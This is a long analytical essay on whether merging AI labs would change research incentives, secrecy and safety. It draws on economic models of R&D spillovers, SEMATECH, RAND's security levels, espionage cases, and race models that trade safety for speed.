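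Later studies disagree about the inverted-U curve. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Griffith and Van Reenen list studies that support the curve in France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and South Africa, find a positive relationship in Spain, and question the curve in Sweden and Japan. They judge that the curve has held up reasonably well, although on average competition seems to help innovation more than it hurts. Griffith also co-wrote the original paper.

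The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the original data with different methods in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025). He found a probability of over 99% that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. But like the original analysis, his assumed that the curve has the same shape in all 17 industries, and he found the result sensitive to that assumption. He also remained worried about using profit margins to measure competition and patents to measure innovation.

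Even if the curve is right, it doesn't help much in choosing between five labs and one. Nearly all the margins in the data are below 15%, and a company with no competitors could have a far higher margin. The curve is more useful for judging whether a field that is already crowded would do more research if another lab joined it.

### Two rivals whose research leaks

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled leakage directly. Two firms make the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, which lowers its production cost, and then chooses how much to produce. The spillover share b is the part of each firm's cost reduction that the other firm gets for free. If b is 0, nothing leaks. If b is 0.5 and firm A's research cuts its own unit cost by $10, firm B's unit cost falls by $5. If b is 1, B benefits as much as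 A.

Firm A's output depends on (2 − b) times its own research plus (2b − 1) times B's research. The factor (2 − b) shrinks as b rises, because A's research then lowers B's costs more. The factor (2b − 1) is negative when b is below 0.5, so B's research hurts A. This is because A loses more from customers switching to B than it gains from the savings that leak to it. When b is above 0.5, B's research helps A.

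Separate rivals ignore these effects on each other. Each does research in proportion to

(2 − b) / (4.5k − (2 − b)(1 + b)).

If the firms instead choose their research jointly to maximise their combined profit, but still compete in selling products, each does research in proportion to

(1 + b) / (4.5k − (1 + b)²).

k combines how steeply the cost of research rises and how fast the product's price falls as the firms sell more. A higher k means less research under both arrangements. The table uses k = 2, and its amounts are expressed as multiples of the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the original cost of a unit. A firm's total cost reduction is (1 + b) times its research, because it benefits from its own research and a share b of the other firm's.

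| Spillover share b | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, coordinated | Total cost reduction, separate | Total cost reduction, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

When b is below 0.5, separate rivals do more research than coordinating firms, because they do it partly to take each other's customers and coordinating firms hold back from that. When b is above 0.5, coordinating firms do more, because each takes into account how much its research helps the other. The threshold is 0.5 for any value of k.

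Separate rivals do less research as leakage increases, yet their costs fall furthest at b = 0.5. Up to that point, what each firm gains from the other's research outweighs the research that leakage discourages, but beyond it the lost research matters more. The effect is modest with two firms, whose cost reduction at b = 0.5 is only 17% larger than with no leakage or complete leakage. Extending the same equations to five equal firms leaves the largest cost reduction at 0.33, still at b = 0.5, but the reduction with no leakage or complete leakage drops to 0.16, so the amount of leakage matters more when there are more labs.

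d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also considered a full merger, in which the two firms coordinate research and production. In a later correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) confirmed that the merged firm does more research than separate rivals only if b is above 0.41. With no leakage it does half as much per laboratory (0.14 against 0.29), which agrees with Arrow. But a merger would also change b. They treat integrated laboratories that communicate perfectly as having b = 1, and then the merged firm's cost reduction is 1.00, three times the best that separate rivals can do. If k is larger, the ratio falls towards two.

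That large advantage comes partly from assuming that the two laboratories never find the same thing, so their results add up. AI labs probably repeat many of each other's discoveries, and a merged lab gains nothing from sharing what both halves already know. The merged firm also passes on less of its savings to customers. At b = 0.8 it cuts costs more than coordinating rivals do but sells about a fifth less, because it has no competitor to hold its prices down. If leakage is high, customers do best in the model when firms share research but keep their products separate.

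### Applying the model to AI

Nobody has measured b for AI labs, and it can't be calculated from the delays between labs alone. Suppose rivals get a method four months after the lab that discovered it. If something better replaces the method after a year, rivals have it for two thirds of its useful life, so b is roughly 0.67. If that happens after six months, b is roughly 0.33. The same delay can put b above or below the threshold, depending on how fast methods become obsolete. Copying is also often incomplete, which lowers b further.

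The value of b probably also differs between kinds of research. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected general research to leak more than work on a specific product. An idea for a new network design can be explained in a sentence, while a fix for one lab's training software may be useless to other labs. If general research does leak more, competing labs have the weakest incentive to do the research that would help the whole field most, and a merger would change that kind of research more than routine engineering.

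The model also has only one generation of products. In AI, a leaked method gives rivals a better starting point for their next system, and their improvements may leak back to the original lab. That makes leakage less harmful to that lab than the model implies. But a lab that expects rivals to catch up before its next release may decide that the current one isn't worth the effort.

The model also has no prize for being first. Each firm's profit depends smoothly on its costs, so a firm that is slightly behind earns slightly less. If the first lab to reach some capability takes most of the market, or gains AI researchers that keep it ahead, each lab may spend far more than the formula predicts, even if almost everything leaks.

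The model's largest omission is catastrophe. It counts lower prices and higher profits as benefits, but leaves out any harm from research, including the risks that labs in a hurry might impose on everyone else. In the model, all the private arrangements do too little research. Someone who thinks frontier AI is advancing too fast would prefer the arrangements that do less research in the table, which are separate rivals if leakage is high and coordination if it is low.

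### Evidence from other industries

One firm's research can help other firms that use similar technology and hurt firms that sell competing products. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated these effects in data on American companies. It used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the causal effects, because firms may do more research just when their field is doing well. The benefits to other firms were much larger than the harm to competitors, and the gain to society was at least twice the gain to the company that paid for the research. A 2007 version of the paper found the same spillovers within three high-tech sectors.

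Companies that ignore half or more of the benefits of their research will tend to do too little of it, which is some reason to coordinate or subsidise research. But the estimate is an average over many industries, and it leaves out the harms people fear from advanced AI. If each advance also makes a disaster more likely, the total benefit to society could be less than the lab's own profit.

The best-studied case of competitors sharing research is SEMATECH, which 14 American chip companies formed in 1987 when they were losing ground to Japan. Its budget was about $200 million a year, almost half of it from the US government. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and members lent more than half of the 400 technical staff. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing methods and could not sell chips, so its members shared some research while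 still competing for customers.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested how SEMATECH membership affected research spending. SEMATECH might have led its members to do more research of the kind that leaks, or let them spend less by no longer duplicating each other's work. They compared members with other firms in a sample of 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for each firm's usual research spending, its age and changes that affected the whole industry. Membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points is about $300 million a year, or 9% of all research spending in the sample. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members were getting the same knowledge more cheaply.

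The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Only six of the 14 members were in the sample, and the productivity results were too imprecise to show whether members learned as much as before. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran the analysis with the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. In one version that gave all firms equal weight, an estimated fall of 1.04 points shrank to 0.01, but a fall of about 1.5 points remained when larger firms counted for more. They also found that 12 of the 71 companies did not make or design chips.

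They also objected to the interpretation, arguing that sharing can increase research if it makes new projects affordable. Suppose two companies each have a $30 million project that would bring in $110 million but first requires $90 million of preliminary work. Neither will start alone, because the total cost is $120 million. If they share the preliminary work, each pays $75 million in total and both go ahead. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to $150 million. Similarly, labs that pooled their early experiments might use the savings for projects none of them could afford before.

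A fall in spending would also fit the model of rivals whose research leaks, in which coordination reduces research when b is below 0.5. In *Sematech* (1996), Irwin and Klenow report that most chip-production knowledge stays inside the company that gained it, although a significant fraction spills over. That suggests a low b, at least for production know-how. So members might have spent less because they avoided duplicate work, because they competed less hard through research, or both.

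SEMATECH's members found it worth paying for, and they contributed more after government funding ended in 1996 than they had before. But three members had left by early 1993, complaining that the consortium had moved from developing processes to funding equipment makers. SEMATECH is better evidence that competing AI labs can share part of their research than that they should merge all of it.

Bell, the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor in its laboratories in 1947, so a monopoly can do outstanding research. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other owners. Free licensing raised the number of inventions that built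 on Bell's patents by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies.

In the published version (2020), Watzinger and colleagues report that the lasting increase came only in industries outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated telecommunications and could shut competitors out, which is probably why free patents made little difference there. A centralised AI project that published its methods might have a similar effect. Companies in other fields could build on the methods, but if the law allowed only one lab to train frontier models, nobody else could use them to train a better one.

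Schumpeter worried that a company may make fewer discoveries if it expects to have to give them away. The Bell case doesn't show this cost, because the decree applied to patents that Bell already had and so couldn't discourage the research behind them. Patents are also public documents, so the decree gave other companies permission to use ideas they could already read about. AI labs mostly protect their methods by keeping them secret, so releasing those methods would give other companies new knowledge as well as permission to use it.

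Evidence from cartels points towards Schumpeter's view. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a 2020 study by Kang of all prosecuted American cartels, which found more innovation while the cartels operated than when they were suppressed. Kang attributes this to the members having more money to invest. If that is the reason, the result is weak evidence about AI labs that can raise money from investors.

### Why AI labs invest so much when their leads are short

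The leading labs are only weeks or months apart, yet in late 2026 Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that such leads are very hard to keep. In advanced chipmaking and stealth aircraft, leaders have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage is in factories and in manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI methods are much easier to copy. The paper warns against over-investing in an advantage that others can take.

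The theory predicts that labs with a lot of leakage do less research than they would without it. Nobody knows how much they would spend without leakage, so high spending doesn't by itself contradict the theory. The spending still needs explaining, and there are several possible explanations.

One explanation is that rivals can't copy a lab's chips as they can its methods. A rival that learns a method still needs its own compute to use it and to serve customers. This explanation is incomplete, though, because labs also spend heavily on experiments, whose results rivals could often use.

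A short lead may also be worth a lot of money. If customers who spend $30 billion a year switch to whichever model is best, a four-month lead brings in $10 billion of revenue, and labs can compete for the same amount again with the next model. Arbel and Tokson point out that customers also care about price, speed and reliability, so not all of them would switch.

Labs may also invest mainly to avoid falling behind. Aghion and colleagues describe this incentive for evenly matched firms, and it can be strong even if no lab ever gets far ahead. The spending would then be partly wasteful from society's point of view, because each lab counts customers taken from the others as a gain. Griffith and Van Reenen note that most studies of other industries find this waste to be smaller than the benefits that spill over.

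Another possible reason is that labs and their investors expect a lasting lead once AI systems do most of the research. Arbel and Tokson doubt it would last, because performance grows only with the logarithm of compute and electricity and factories will limit growth. But a lead can keep growing if better AI makes research productive enough, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI had not reached that threshold but was getting closer. A lab that expects to cross it soon could rationally spend heavily on a lead of a few months.

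Investors might be wrong, as they have been in earlier booms. Some founders want to build advanced AI, or to make sure someone careful builds it, whether or not it is profitable.

The effect of a merger depends on which of these explanations is right. If labs spend mainly out of fear of one another, a merged American lab would face that pressure only from foreign labs and might invest much less. In the earlier example of three labs that repeat a tenth of their experiments, a 13% drop in compute would cancel all the merger's savings on duplicate experiments and duplicate final training runs. If labs spend because customers will pay for better models, a private monopoly would still have a reason to invest, though Arrow's argument suggests a weaker one. If labs hope to be first to automate research, a national merger would barely weaken that motive as long as a foreign lab could get there first.

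## What secrecy costs and whether one lab would keep secrets better

A lab can reduce leaks by guarding its methods more closely, but the precautions slow its own research. Whether a single lab would keep secrets better than several, as its advocates often expect, depends largely on how many of its staff know each secret.

### A file and an idea

Model weights are stored in a file, and a lab can keep every copy on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data leaves them. If the file is one terabyte and the lab caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, copying it out takes about three months. A page of notes on a training method would pass through the same connection in a fraction of a second, and an employee could also remember what it says.

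Such notes contain an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend in their RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Experts told them that an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. A custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal.

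A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, but has only that model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward, if the thief has the necessary chips, data and engineers. A terrorist group would therefore want the weights, while a large foreign lab might gain more from the insight.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for insights, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the last. The levels build on an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights.

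| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | What the lab adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic precautions |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good practice everywhere, and sensitive work shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research |
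| 4 | Leading intelligence agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, exit screening, travel rules |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Cleared staff who work only at approved sites |

The levels rest mainly on expert judgment. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty specialists in AI and security judged which attackers could use each method and how well each defence would work. The RAND team compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong, and later asked for comments on a draft. The result is a reasoned checklist, but it does not estimate how often a lab at each level would lose a secret or how much slower its research would be.

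The report lists 44 methods of attack in nine classes: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing access controls, exploiting AI systems, human intelligence, surveillance of data and networks, physical intrusion, and attacks through suppliers. Only seven are in the human intelligence class, which means getting secrets from people, but the workshop participants consistently gave it the highest priority. They worried about spies and about employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties. The methods they thought an amateur could use also mostly depend on mistakes by the lab's staff.

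At Level 4, researchers would do the most sensitive work on isolated networks, in buildings without wireless internet, and some of it would require a second person to be present. Staff would go through screening when they leave, report certain relationships and submit publications for review. They could work remotely only from fixed, approved places. AI coding assistants would have to run on local machines, which is easier for a frontier lab than for most companies because the lab has its own models.

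At level 5, people could work on protected insights only at approved sites, which might include living quarters. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging for AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Preparing the buildings and vetting the staff could also take years.

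The experts disagreed sharply about whether a particular lab's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption such measures would cause. Those who wanted strict security mostly accepted that it would be expensive, and those who emphasised the expense mostly accepted that strict security would be needed to stop strong attackers.

### Whether one lab is easier to defend

Forethought suggests that merging several projects into one might reduce their attack surface, the set of places where an attacker could get in. The merged lab would have fewer copies of similar systems, and its security staff could check one set of suppliers and software libraries instead of a separate set for each project.

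The number of labs matters most for the security of weights, because a thief who wants a frontier model needs to steal only one lab's weights. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A single lab with the same security has a 10% chance. For insights, if each of the five labs holds a different fifth of the field's secrets, the expected loss is 10% of the secrets with either five labs or one, but a thief who gets into the single lab may get all of them.

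The calculation assumes that attackers make one attempt on each lab. If they instead make all five attempts on the merged lab, and each still has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 41%. Merging then reduces the risk only if the merged lab also combines the five security budgets and uses them to make each attempt less likely to succeed.

Attackers would probably redirect their effort to a single lab. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, says that concentrating so much value in a few AI companies already makes them bigger targets. The RAND framework suggests that having only one lab to attack would help the leading cyber powers more with level-5 operations than with level-4 ones. Each can run only a handful of level-5 operations, but more than 100 level-4 operations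 a year, enough to cover five labs easily. Publicly announcing a national project might also bring these attacks forward, before the project had finished its secure buildings.

The other argument for one lab is that it would get more help from the state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Governments can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on intelligence agencies' knowledge of foreign attacks. Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal an advanced model's weights from a private company if it made this its top priority, even after a crash programme to improve security. The expert thought getting the risk below 10% would more or less require a government project.

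But the state's own record is poor. According to the same essays, hackers took 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The essays also note that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour, which suggests that private companies can protect secrets quite well from ordinary competitors, though intelligence agencies are harder to defend against.

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) explains why competing labs may spend too little on security. The strictest protections are too expensive for any one company and might slow it down, so a careful lab could lose to a careless one. Each lab also benefits when somebody else fixes a flaw in software they all use, so each has a reason to wait. Delaney and Acharya propose that the government share threat intelligence, run mock attacks and help companies reach the highest level of security, none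 of which requires a merger. Requiring the same security of every lab would also remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. The government has started to deal with the companies as a group. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a task force that will work with AI companies and others.

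### How many people know

Suppose each of the n people who know a secret has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses invented values of p, the lower of which might represent a lab with much better vetting and monitoring.

| People who know the secret | Chance of a leak within a year, p = 0.1% | Average wait for a leak, p = 0.1% | Chance of a leak within a year, p = 0.02% |
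|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 5 years | 4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 year | 18% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 4 months | 45% |

If three labs, each with 1,000 people who know its secrets, merge and share everything, the risk of each secret leaking rises from 63% to 95%. Limiting each secret to 200 people would cut the risk to 18%, whether the labs merge or stay separate. If the merged lab shares everything but its vetting is five times as good, the risk is 45%, which is still lower than the original labs' 63%. Separate labs with equally good vetting would have a risk of 18%.

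The increase from 63% to 95% applies only to a secret that just one of the labs had before the merger. If all three had already made the discovery, 3,000 people knew it before the merger, and the risk was already 95%. So the more the labs' discoveries overlap, the more compute a merger saves and the less it harms secrecy.

Compartmentalisation, which limits each employee to the information needed for one part of the work, also reduces how much a single leaker can take. Suppose a lab has 20 important secrets, each known to a different group of 200 people. In a typical year it would lose three or four of them. If all 3,000 employees knew every secret, any one leaker could leak them all. Aschenbrenner thought the groups could be much smaller. He estimated that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens at a given lab needed the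 key details of any one breakthrough. If 50 people know a secret, the risk that it leaks in a given year is about 5%.

Real leaks are not independent. A hacker who gets into an internal messaging system may expose the knowledge of hundreds of people at once, however trustworthy they are. Staff also differ in what they know, and many leaks convey only part of a method. The formula is a reasonable guide to whether the risk rises or falls as more people know a secret, but it can't predict how often a lab will lose one.

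### What compartmentalisation does to the gains from merging

Much of the case for merging depends on researchers seeing one another's work. In the earlier example of three labs that all repeat half of their experiments, a merger saved 36.7% of research compute. If security rules stop the three groups within the merged lab from seeing one another's experiments, the saving falls to 6.7%.

The lab could divide people by subject instead, with one group for training data and another for network design. That would remove the repetition within each subject. But the best mixture of data may depend on the network design, and the data group could no longer freely learn which designs were working. A few directors could see everything and pass on what each group needed. They would have to recognise useful connections that their researchers might otherwise have found, and they would be the most valuable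 people for a spy to recruit.

Nobody has measured how much strict security would slow an AI lab. Aschenbrenner considered a slowdown of 10% and argued that the country should accept it, since keeping 90% of its speed as a national advantage is better than having everything stolen. That comparison assumes that secrecy works completely and that everything leaks immediately without it. A more realistic test is how long secrecy delays a foreign lab. Work that would have taken 24 months takes 26.7 at 90% speed, so the precautions increase the lead only if they delay the foreign lab by more than 2.7 months. If level 5 security halved the speed of research, the delay would have to be more than two years.

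Strict vetting could also exclude some of a lab's best people. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and that much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. A national project that refused to clear foreign nationals would lose their work, and some might take what they know to a lab abroad.

### Wartime secrecy orders

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies how secrecy affects research, using US patent secrecy orders from the Second World War. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, with up to two years in prison for those who disobeyed. It issued more than 11,000 orders, about one for every 25 applications, and in November 1945 it cancelled most of those still in force.

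Companies with a larger share of their patent applications under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small companies and those without wartime government research contracts. Some may have kept doing research and protected it as trade secrets, but Gross thinks a real change in research is more likely, because large companies, which can rely on trade secrets more easily, reacted less.

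Secrecy also delayed the work that others built on these inventions. Important inventions were more likely to become secret, so comparing secret patents with public ones would be misleading. Gross instead compared inventions kept secret for several years with those kept secret for only a few months, adjusting for technical field and filing date. Among companies without government contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The difference was largest in patents filed three or four years after the invention and then faded, so inventors seem to have caught up once the information was public.

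The wartime secrecy orders caused no detectable loss for inventions by government contractors, who could ask permission to share them, especially with military suppliers. This is mildly encouraging for a centralised project, because researchers inside it might keep the access they need while the loss falls on outsiders. But today's AI labs already withhold most of their methods, so a formal secrecy rule would take less away from outsiders than the wartime orders did.

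The orders seem to have kept information out of print. Gross traced 1,143 new technical words from the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and in books until 1945. This is good evidence about publication but weak evidence about spying, since a foreign agent who learned of an invention would not have published it.

### Spies in the Manhattan Project

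The Manhattan Project is a better test of how well secrecy works against spies. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what the job required, and most workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb. But at Los Alamos, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists be able to discuss one another's problems, and the laboratory held a regular colloquium for them. Groves accepted this because the design work needed it.

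The Soviet Union had several sources inside the Manhattan Project. At Los Alamos, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall separately passed on information about the plutonium bomb, and the machinist David Greenglass gave further details. George Koval, a Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

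The Manhattan Project was a single state-run project with military security and strict compartments, yet it failed to keep the bomb's design secret. The worst leaks came from Los Alamos, where the compartments were loosest, which is consistent with a secret being more likely to leak when more people know it. But the looser rules also helped Los Alamos finish the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, one of the spies there, had arrived with a group of British scientists, and the Americans relied on British vetting. An international AI project would face the same difficulty, because its secrets would be only as safe as the screening done by its least careful member.

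Secrecy may have worked better against Germany. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. According to Situational Awareness, German scientists then measured graphite incorrectly, had no published result to check against, and chose heavy water instead, which doomed their project. Some historians doubt that this error was decisive, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the problem to impurities in the graphite.

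### Leaks to domestic and foreign rivals

Suppose American labs are four months ahead of foreign ones, and three of those months depend on a single method. If the method leaks to a foreign lab, the lead falls to one month. If it leaks to another American lab, the lead stays at four months and may grow once two labs are improving the method. A government that cares about its lead would want to stop only the foreign leak, while someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might want to stop both.

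Labs can't easily block leaks abroad without also blocking leaks to domestic competitors, or the reverse. Mint reports that OpenAI warns its staff that both competitors and states may offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them. Employees also change jobs often, and xAI accused an engineer who went to OpenAI of taking confidential information. Foreign labs can hire these employees too. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

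A domestic leak also makes a foreign one more likely, because more people then know the secret. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking a method abroad, the yearly risk of a foreign leak rises from 63% to 86% when the method spreads from one lab of 1,000 people to a second lab of the same size.

The best secrecy argument for a merger is therefore that a merged lab could stop its staff from talking to outsiders and still spread methods internally. Separate labs with the same rule would stop learning from each other. The merged lab would have to choose which methods to spread, though, because sharing everything brings back the risk of 3,000 people knowing each secret. It might share routine efficiency improvements widely and restrict a few breakthroughs to small groups, but that works only if managers can tell early which discoveries will be important.

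### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the cases since

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He described secrets stored on easily hacked services and discussed at parties in San Francisco. If the labs could protect their methods, he expected the resulting advantage to become as large as having 10 to 100 times more compute.

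That period ended in June 2026 without the long American lead he hoped for, and Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. He listed reinforcement learning among the likely breakthroughs, and it became the basis of reasoning models, which DeepSeek soon matched. The forecast was roughly right about how short the lead would be, but its explanation, theft, remains unproved, since there is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole the method.

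Situational Awareness also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. Chinese companies allegedly sent Claude a huge number of queries, which is weak evidence against this, since a company with Claude's weights could have generated the same answers on its own chips. But the Chinese government might have stolen the weights and kept them from its companies, and companies with stolen research notes would still have needed the queries.

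Security has improved at least somewhat. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind rated itself in 2024 at the lowest level of its own scale for protecting model weights. Delaney and Acharya report that Google described its security for Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, as in line with level 2 of RAND's scale. Level 2 is still below the level meant to stop organised criminals or insiders.

The best-documented theft began before the forecast, in May 2022. Over about a year, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files while he pursued business with Chinese start-ups. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Because the files covered infrastructure rather than training methods, they would have been most useful to a company building its own data centres.

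A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September he received a sentence of one day less than a year. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government had sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him.

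Other cases involve no known foreign government. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models, as Delaney and Acharya recount. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to secretly record conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found an encrypted recorder in a conference room where executives discussed unpublished research and strategy. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to attend those meetings.

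The engineer's lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. OpenAI found no sign that he had improperly accessed or transferred weights or source code, and investigators have not established who, if anyone, received recordings, according to PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026).

These cases can't show how often labs lose secrets, because the most successful spies are the least likely to get caught. But they fit the RAND experts' concern about people and conversations. Keeping the weights on isolated servers would not have protected the discussions in that conference room, and in a merged lab those discussions would have covered the whole country's frontier research.

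## How competition changes the choice between speed and safety

A lab that slows down to test and understand its AI systems makes everyone a little safer, but it bears the commercial cost alone. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this choice, mostly to find out when competing labs take more risk than they would if they acted together. These models help show which assumptions a conclusion depends on. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in them, so their percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts.

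An analysis of competition can assume that a new lab brings its own chips and staff, or that it takes a share of a fixed total. The comparison between one lab and several is on equal terms only under the second assumption.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes the earliest of these models. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

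The maximum m reflects how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. When m is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. The enmity e reflects how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

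Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by m. With n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds to the risk of disaster. These effects balance when every team chooses a safety level of m/(en), where e is enmity, or complete safety if this is above 1. With three teams, m = 2 and e = 1, the safety level is two thirds and the chance of disaster is one third. Because e and n are multiplied together, lowering enmity by a third helps as much as going from three teams to two. If American labs mind losing to each other less than they mind losing to a Chinese lab, merging the American labs would remove the less dangerous part of the rivalry.

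The table applies the paper's formulas to m = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams grows and as teams know more about capabilities. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2 over the second-best team, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The risk is therefore highest when the top teams are close in capability. The leading American labs are only weeks apart on capability tests.

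Armstrong and colleagues found an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If capability matters a great deal, this effect is strong enough that adding teams lowers the risk. When the importance of capability, m, is 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

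The result about knowledge has exceptions too. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work where information lowers the risk. A developer that overestimates its rival may rush more than it would if it knew the truth, and one that learns it is far behind may give up. Teams in the 2013 model never give up, because they lose nothing by trying.

In this model, each added team brings its own capability without reducing that of the others, so the model leaves out the benefits of pooling. It also assumes that a team with no rivals gains nothing from cutting corners and would therefore always choose complete safety. The conclusion that a single lab would be safe depends on this assumption about how the lab behaves.

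### Dividing a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more relevant to a merger because it considers an industry with a fixed pool of resources. In the model, each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. Dividing the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

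They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from reaching AGI.

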